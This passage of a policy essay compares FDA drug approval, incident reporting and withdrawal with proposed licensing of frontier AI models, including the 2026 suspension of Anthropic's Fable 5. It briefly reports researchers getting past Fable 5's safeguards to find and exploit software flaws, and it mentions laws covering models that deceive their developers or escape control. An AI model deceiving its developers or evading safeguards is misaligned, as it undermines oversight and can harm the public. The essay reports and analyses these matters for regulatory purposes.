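A plan like this would work well for filters, standing instructions and small repairs. It could also cover light fine-tuning if the developer repeated every test of dangerous abilities and compared the scores with those of the approved model. It would not work for newly trained weights, because developers train new models largely to gain new abilities, and nobody can set a pass mark for an ability they haven't anticipated.

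The plan also relies on the developer to test honestly, since the regulator doesn't see the results before users get the change. A developer could invent results, as the drugmaker Ranbaxy did. This would be harder if outsiders kept the test questions and ran the tests.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper raised the possibility of monitoring not only finished devices but also the models they are built on when those models come from another company, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Senator Bill Cassidy has since released a draft bill that would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, ExecutiveGov (2026) reports. Comments on the draft were due by 1 December.

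### How the FDA learns of harm

A drug company must report a serious and unexpected reaction to the FDA within 15 days. It sends its other reports every quarter for the first three years after approval and then once a year, according to Mulkey and Tjoe (2020). Doctors and patients can also report reactions voluntarily, but most reactions probably go unreported.

The FDA can learn from a report that someone fell ill after taking a drug, but not whether the drug caused the illness or how many people took it without trouble. Reports are therefore best for detecting rare and distinctive injuries, such as the shortened limbs that thalidomide caused, and much worse for detecting an increase in a common illness.

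Since 2007, the FDA has been able to require safety studies after approval, order changes to a drug's label and restrict how a company distributes the drug. Thalidomide is now sold in the US under such restrictions. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, but only registered doctors may prescribe it, and women taking it who could become pregnant must have regular pregnancy tests.

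A regulator could similarly limit a model's most dangerous abilities to vetted users. The restrictions on thalidomide work partly because patients don't want to harm their babies. With AI, a vetted user might intend harm, so the vetting would have to be much better.

### What the trials of Vioxx missed

The FDA approved Vioxx, a Merck painkiller, in May 1999. Its main attraction was that it caused less stomach bleeding than older painkillers. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials, many for only weeks or months, and the results showed no increase in heart attacks.

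Merck then ran a trial comparing Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The results, published in November 2000, showed heart attacks in 0.4% of the Vioxx group and 0.1% of the naproxen group. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. No one in the trial took a placebo, so the trial couldn't show whether Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks or naproxen lowered it. The FDA and Merck did not add the findings to the label until April 2002.

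In a trial designed to find out whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, 46 of the 1,287 people on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its approval.

In that trial, Vioxx caused about 0.7 extra events for every 100 people taking it for a year. At that rate, if the 5,000 patients in the early trials had each taken it for three months, they would have had about nine extra events on top of about ten that would have happened anyway. Spread over several trials, the extra nine would have been easy to miss. Merck reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months, though other researchers disputed this. If Merck was right, short trials would have missed the problem however many people they included.

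Doctors were unlikely to notice either. About 20 million Americans took Vioxx, and FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that it caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease. A doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would have seen, on average, at most about a third of an extra case. Arthritis patients tend to be older, so a heart attack in one of them would not have seemed unusual.

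Merck's trial could detect the harm because it had a placebo group. A regulator may never have such a comparison for AI. If a model helped criminals commit 5% more fraud, the victims would include people who had never used it, and there would be no similar population without the model to compare them with.

### AI incident reports

Two laws in force in 2026 required reports of incidents with frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect in January, and the EU could enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models from August. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for the reports the Act requires.

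| Rule | What to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| FDA rule for approved drugs | Serious and unexpected reactions | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
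| EU code of practice | Serious security breaches, including stolen weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Deaths | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

New York's RAISE Act has a 72-hour deadline but does not take effect until January 2027.

California requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, whereas the EU code requires one whether or not anyone is hurt. The EU's approach is better, because officials may have only a few days to find the thief before copies spread. California's law also might not have required a report of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, since nobody was physically hurt. That would have depended on whether the agents' behaviour met the law's narrow definition of deception.

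The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends reporting near misses too, and extending the duty to companies that build on a model. It also suggests an ombudsman to record complaints from the public. These measures would help, but victims can't report a model if they don't know it was involved. The FDA can require device makers to keep records for tracing patients, according to the eCFR, but no AI developer could keep a list of the strangers its customers might harm.

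A developer that runs a model on its own servers can examine the requests and may spot attempted misuse before anyone is hurt, whereas a drug company can't observe patients using its drugs. The developer loses this advantage when people run the model on their own computers.

### Withdrawing approval

The FDA must offer a company a hearing before it withdraws approval of a drug. The main grounds for withdrawal are that:

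- evidence shows that the drug is unsafe;
- new evidence, taken together with the old, means that the drug is no longer shown to be safe;
- new information leaves the drug without substantial evidence that it works;
- the application contained a false statement about something important.

To withdraw a drug's approval over safety, the FDA must first produce evidence that raises serious questions about the drug's safety, as a federal appeals court held under a similar provision for animal drugs in *Rhone-Poulenc v. FDA* (1980). The company must then show that the drug is safe. This protects the company from losing its approval over a rumour, but doesn't require the FDA to prove that the drug has hurt people.

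An AI law could divide the burden of proof in the same way. If outside researchers showed that they could reliably get past a model's safeguards, the developer would have to fix the fault or show that it didn't matter. The FRONTIER Act would instead put the whole burden on the government.

Because hearings are slow, the law lets the health secretary suspend a drug's approval at once if the drug poses an imminent hazard, and hold the hearing afterwards. The secretary can't delegate this decision to the FDA. In 1977, the secretary used this power against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. The FDA can itself suspend a device's approval if continued sales would probably cause death or serious harm, but it must offer an informal hearing first.

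Companies often withdraw a dangerous drug themselves, as Merck did with Vioxx. They face lawsuits if they keep selling it, and they still need the FDA's approval for their next product.

### Approval on early evidence

For some serious diseases, the FDA grants accelerated approval before it knows whether a drug helps patients live longer or better. The company shows that the drug has an effect likely to predict that benefit, such as shrinking a tumour, and must then confirm the benefit in a further trial.

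Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, shows how long withdrawal can take. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011. In the confirmatory trial, published in 2019, 11.0% of the women who took it gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in October 2020, but the maker asked for a hearing, and the approval didn't end until April 2023, more than three years after the trial was published.

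In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and made withdrawal faster. The FDA is considering a similar approach for generative AI devices, in which it might accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

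A regulator could likewise approve a frontier model for a limited number of users while the developer gathers more evidence. This would reveal common faults, but it could easily miss misuse. Suppose one user in 100,000 would try to use the model for a serious attack. A random group of 10,000 users would have a 90% chance of including no such person, and vetting the users would make that chance even higher. A group of 10 million users would include about 100 such people.

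The case for accepting uncertain risks is also weaker for AI than for medicine. A patient with a fatal disease may reasonably accept a drug whose effects are uncertain because waiting could be worse. Most users of a new AI model can keep using the old one, and the people at risk include others who never consented.

A conditional release would still be safer than an immediate full release. The permission should expire on a fixed date unless the developer has submitted the missing evidence, so that a developer that delays would lose its market. Makena's maker, by contrast, had an incentive to delay because it could keep selling the drug until the hearing was over.

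### Hosted models and released weights

A developer can withdraw a hosted model in minutes, much faster than a company can recall a drug from thousands of pharmacies. The developer can also switch off one tool, block one group of customers or return to an earlier version. The FDA suggests that makers of AI devices consider how they would reverse a bad update.

Suddenly withdrawing a model can hurt people who depend on it. A hospital might use it to sort urgent messages, and a software company might have built its whole product on it. The government's overnight freeze of Anthropic's most powerful models in June 2026 showed how quickly customers can lose access. Regulators could reduce the damage by requiring developers to keep an older approved version ready as a substitute. If the danger isn't immediate, they could also give customers time to switch.

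Withdrawal does not work for published weights. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA can reverse an approval in practice because it has the power to remove the drug. In 1937 the agency was able to recover most of the Elixir Sulfanilamide, and nobody could make more from what was left. But anyone with one surviving copy of a model's weights can make any number of others. The Ada Lovelace Institute would require hosting sites to take down harmful models, but this only makes the weights harder to find.

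A mistaken approval can do much more harm if the model's weights are public. Suppose a model causes $1 billion of harm a month and the regulator takes six months to notice. If the model is hosted, withdrawing it limits the harm to about $6 billion. If the weights are public and misuse continues for three years, the harm reaches $36 billion, and the regulator gains little by noticing early.

A developer could offer a model on its own servers first and apply to publish the weights later. The regulator would then have some experience with the model before making a decision it can't reverse. However, that experience would come from a model with filters and monitoring, so the developer would still have to test the weights without those safeguards.

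Theft of a model's weights can make withdrawal ineffective, as publication can, even if the regulator approved the model only for hosted use. Cancelling the approval would cut off the developer's customers but would not stop a thief from running the stolen copy. A regulator that relies on being able to withdraw a hosted model therefore has to check the developer's security before approving it.

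## Keeping the decision lawful and independent

An official who can keep a model off the market can abuse that power, for instance to punish a company that has annoyed the president. US drug law has procedures that make this harder. In June 2026, the federal government forced two frontier models off the market without any such procedures.

### What binds the FDA when it refuses a drug

The FDA has only the powers that Congress gave it. In 1996 it tried to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine. The Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) that Congress had not given the agency that authority, and Congress did not grant it until 2009.

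A drug company can read the grounds for refusal in the statute before it runs its first trial. The FDA fills in the details through regulations, which it must normally propose for public comment, and through guidance. Companies don't have to follow the guidance, but FDA staff need a good reason and a supervisor's agreement to depart from it.

For hard decisions, the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts, which usually meets in public and votes. The vote isn't binding, but the public can see when the agency departs from it.

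When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it gives the company its reasons in writing. The company can appeal to more senior officials or ask for a formal hearing, and it has 60 days to challenge a final refusal in a federal appeals court. Few companies go that far, because they will need the same agency to approve their next drug. Still, officials know they may have to defend their reasons to a judge.

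None of this makes the FDA independent of the president, who can dismiss its commissioner. The health secretary can also overrule the agency.

### Political pressure over Plan B

In 2003 the maker of Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, asked the FDA to let women buy it without a prescription. The agency's advisers voted 23 to 4 in favour. In May 2004 the FDA refused, citing a lack of data on girls under 16.

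The GAO found the decision unusual in several ways. The directors of the offices that reviewed the application disagreed with the refusal and did not sign it. Officials also gave conflicting accounts of whether the agency's leaders had decided before the reviews were complete. In 2009 federal judge Edward Korman found that the FDA had acted in bad faith and under political pressure, and ordered it to let 17-year-olds buy the drug.

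The pressure came from both parties. In 2011, under President Obama, the FDA was ready to remove the age limit, but the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled it. Korman ordered the government to lift the restrictions in April 2013, and it gave in that June.

The FDA's procedures therefore didn't prevent political interference. But the advisers had voted in public and the office directors had not signed the refusal, which helped auditors and a judge expose the interference. Correcting the decision still took about nine years. An AI company would gain little from winning that slowly, since the typical lead lasts seven weeks. Advocacy groups and individual women brought the lawsuit, but a company may be reluctant to sue an agency it depends on.

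### Fees from the companies under review

Industry fees, which cover 77% of the cost of the FDA's drug programme, are another possible source of pressure. Every five years, the agency negotiates its review targets with the companies that pay the fees, and Congress then renews them. If Congress let the fees lapse, the FDA would lose the money for most of its drug reviewers. Critics argue that this arrangement makes the agency treat companies as customers.

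In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data. The study also concerns haste more than favouritism, and an agency funded by taxes could face the same deadlines.

The FDA's approval of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, is a clearer example of an agency getting too close to a company. In November 2020, none of the FDA's outside advisers voted to accept the one favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. The agency approved the drug anyway the following June, and three advisers resigned. Congressional investigators later found that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with the drug's maker, Biogen, and had prepared a joint briefing document with the company for the advisers, though nobody has shown that fees caused this.

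A company pays its application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The law also sets a formula for the total the agency collects, so approving one more drug doesn't enlarge its budget. Negotiating fees and deadlines with the industry is the larger danger, and it would be worse in AI because there are so few frontier developers. If six of them paid equal shares, each would supply a sixth of the fee income. Congress could avoid much of this danger by setting the fees and deadlines itself.

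### Review without a statute

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to a small group of partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The next month Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said the government might issue an order under which such models would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug," according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order*. CAISI, the federal centre that would probably have done much of the testing, had about 30 staff.

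President Trump was due to sign the order in late May. The White House called off the signing after it had invited the heads of leading AI companies, Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump said he was worried about losing the lead over China. The draft had given the government 90 days to review a model, and the final version cut this to 30, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites reports that the investor David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, helped persuade Trump to wait and dropped his opposition after the review period was cut.

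On 2 June, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order under which the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models." Developers can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to "other trusted partners." The order doesn't define these partners or set a date for public release. It expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

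Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was only for selected cyber-defence partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either version. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

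According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger, and the government offered only verbal evidence. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same code.

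Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. An unnamed White House official gave Politico a different account, describing export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." Without a published finding, outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate.

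The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. He did not publish a general rule that would let the next company know what to expect.

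The government next asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and on 26 June the company restricted it to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. According to Steptoe, the list was secret and nobody could apply to join it. The administration cleared a broad launch on about 8 July. OpenAI cooperated but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default."

The White House finished its voluntary framework in early August and discussed it with leading companies. The order had classified only the threshold for covering a model, so outsiders expected to see the framework itself, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration instead shared the details only with participating companies. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and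 Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public didn't know which models it covered.

The public accord that six companies signed on 29 September is only a page long and has no formal means of enforcement. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team to test those controls, outside auditors, and a board committee to review the audits. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is to report within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, the six companies committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January, as CNA reported, and they would write those standards themselves.

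### Whether this amounts to licensing

The administration's official position is that review is voluntary, and the text of the June order supports this. Critics on the left and right think the government's actions matter more than the text. The libertarian Cato Institute calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it in some ways worse than a formal one. Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but it acknowledges that the FDA has an established process, must decide on technical grounds and answers to Congress. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

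*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a more practical complaint, that even the administration didn't seem to know what a company had to do to get permission. The critics are right that this was a form of licensing, since by the end of June two leading developers had needed the government's consent to offer their newest models to everyone. But it was not approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense, because the government had not told developers which tests to run or how it would use the results.

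| Safeguard | FDA and drugs | Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute written for drugs | Export controls |
| Standard | Published grounds for refusal or withdrawal | No published standard |
| Reasons | Specific and in writing | Letter without details, then verbal evidence |
| Expert advice | Public committee for some hard cases | No public review |
| Hearing | Before a final refusal, or soon after an emergency suspension | Private talks |
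| Courts | Review of the evidence | Very limited review |

The FDA comparison doesn't mean that the government should have waited, since drug law also allows an immediate suspension in an emergency.

The Brennan Center asks who has the final say when government testers and a developer disagree, or when the 30 days run out. Formally the developer does, because the scheme is voluntary, but a developer that went ahead would have to worry about retaliation. The order also splits the work among several agencies. It gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role, yet Commerce was the agency that acted against Fable 5.

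### Where the legal authority would come from

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory licensing system without a new law or at least a plausible basis in an existing one. The tobacco case supports this view, and the Supreme Court has since required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic and political importance. Which AI models Americans may use would probably be such a question.

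Export controls gave the administration a way around this problem. Congress has authorised the Commerce Department to control exports of sensitive technology, and under long-standing rules, sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The department has controlled encryption software for decades. But the Atlantic Council argues that such controls normally target particular uses, such as developing a weapon, and are poorly suited to shutting off a public service.

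Congress also exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary court review. A company can claim that the government violated the Constitution or went beyond its powers, but it generally can't ask a judge to check whether the evidence justified the decision. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no court decided whether the law applied this broadly.

A statute would settle who has authority, but it might not limit how officials use that authority. If Congress had simply let the president block any "unsafe" model, the June suspension would have been easier to defend in court but no better justified.

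### Capture by large developers

Large developers can afford costs that would stop smaller rivals. The FDA's $4.6 million application fee, for example, would be nearly half the cost of a $10 million model. Baker Botts reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition.

Informal review can favour large companies too. Just Security points out that the June order has the government design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. The biggest companies can then help choose the "trusted partners" who get new models first. One law firm soon advised clients to contact the agencies early to improve their chances of being chosen. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) described discontent among companies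 outside the group.

A small developer can at least read and challenge a published rule, even one that large companies helped to write. A statute could also exempt models without dangerous abilities and reduce fees for small companies, as the FDA does. It would be harder to keep the regulator's staff from depending on the industry, since most people with the right skills work in it or may want to. Requiring staff to wait before taking industry jobs would help, but would also make it harder to recruit them.

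### Retaliation against disfavoured firms

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it suspended Fable 5. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to drop contract limits on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center, though the litigation continued. The administration's allies denied that the dispute was connected to Fable 5. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, could not tell whether the suspension was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery," Steptoe reports.

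Even the Center for American Progress, which is very critical of Trump, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But when officials give no reasons, it is hard to tell an honest decision from a vindictive one. Companies may then avoid offending the president on unrelated matters, which would give him influence over them even if he never punished anyone.

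The Atlantic Council proposes that the government publish its criteria and make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it suspends a model. Congress would get the finding within 48 hours, the company could appeal, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. In the Fable 5 case, a written finding would have given Anthropic something to answer on the first day. The 30-day limit would have made no difference, because the model was back after 19 days.

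The Atlantic Council would also have CAISI do the testing and let the Commerce Department's export-control bureau restrict a model only after a written CAISI finding. An official with a grudge would then need the testers' agreement first. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the same secretary could pressure both. Congress could instead create a separate commission whose members serve fixed terms. However, the Supreme Court has become more sceptical of laws that protect such officials from dismissal, so written reasons and quick court review are probably more reliable safeguards.

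### Free speech and permission to release a model

The First Amendment creates a problem for AI regulators that drug regulators mostly avoid. People use AI models to write and to find information, and a developer may argue that how it trains a model to answer is also expression. Courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require the government's permission before speaking or publishing.

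The closest precedent also involved export controls. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish an encryption program online, and he sued. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. The court withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did, so the question remained unsettled.

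A model's weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does, because a training process produces them and nobody can read an idea in a list of billions of numbers. The text that people write with a model has a much stronger claim. A court might therefore treat the weights mainly as a functional product, but still ask how much a ban on releasing them would restrict what users can say or learn.

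If courts treated approval as censorship, Congress might not be able to put the burden of proof on developers. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film board, the Supreme Court held that a censor must act quickly, go to court itself and prove that it may ban the film. A system like the FDA's would fail that standard because the applicant bears the burden of proof, but Anthropic's draft bill comes close to meeting it because the government would have to persuade a judge.

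Courts are more lenient toward permit requirements that don't depend on the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court let a city require permits for large gatherings in its parks without going to court each time. The city still needed clear standards, and applicants had to be able to challenge a refusal in court. An AI law would have the best chance of being upheld if it followed this model and tested only whether a system could do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network.

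This distinction is harder to draw for biological weapons, because a chatbot helps mainly by supplying words. A developer could argue that banning the release of a model that explains how to make a virus regulates content. The government would then need a very strong reason and a narrow rule. Preventing mass deaths is about as strong a reason as it could have, but the rule would have to cover detailed help with weapons without restricting ordinary biology.

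Officials could also use a safety review to control what a model says about politics. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government able to delay a company's revenue can extract concessions on speech. The Trump administration has already issued an order against "woke AI," and China's filing system shows that a government can test models for political content before launch. Congress could ban political conditions on approval and require the regulator to publish every condition it sets, with only dangerous technical details removed. Without publication, the ban would be hard to enforce, because a developer waiting for approval would have good reason to accept a political demand quietly.
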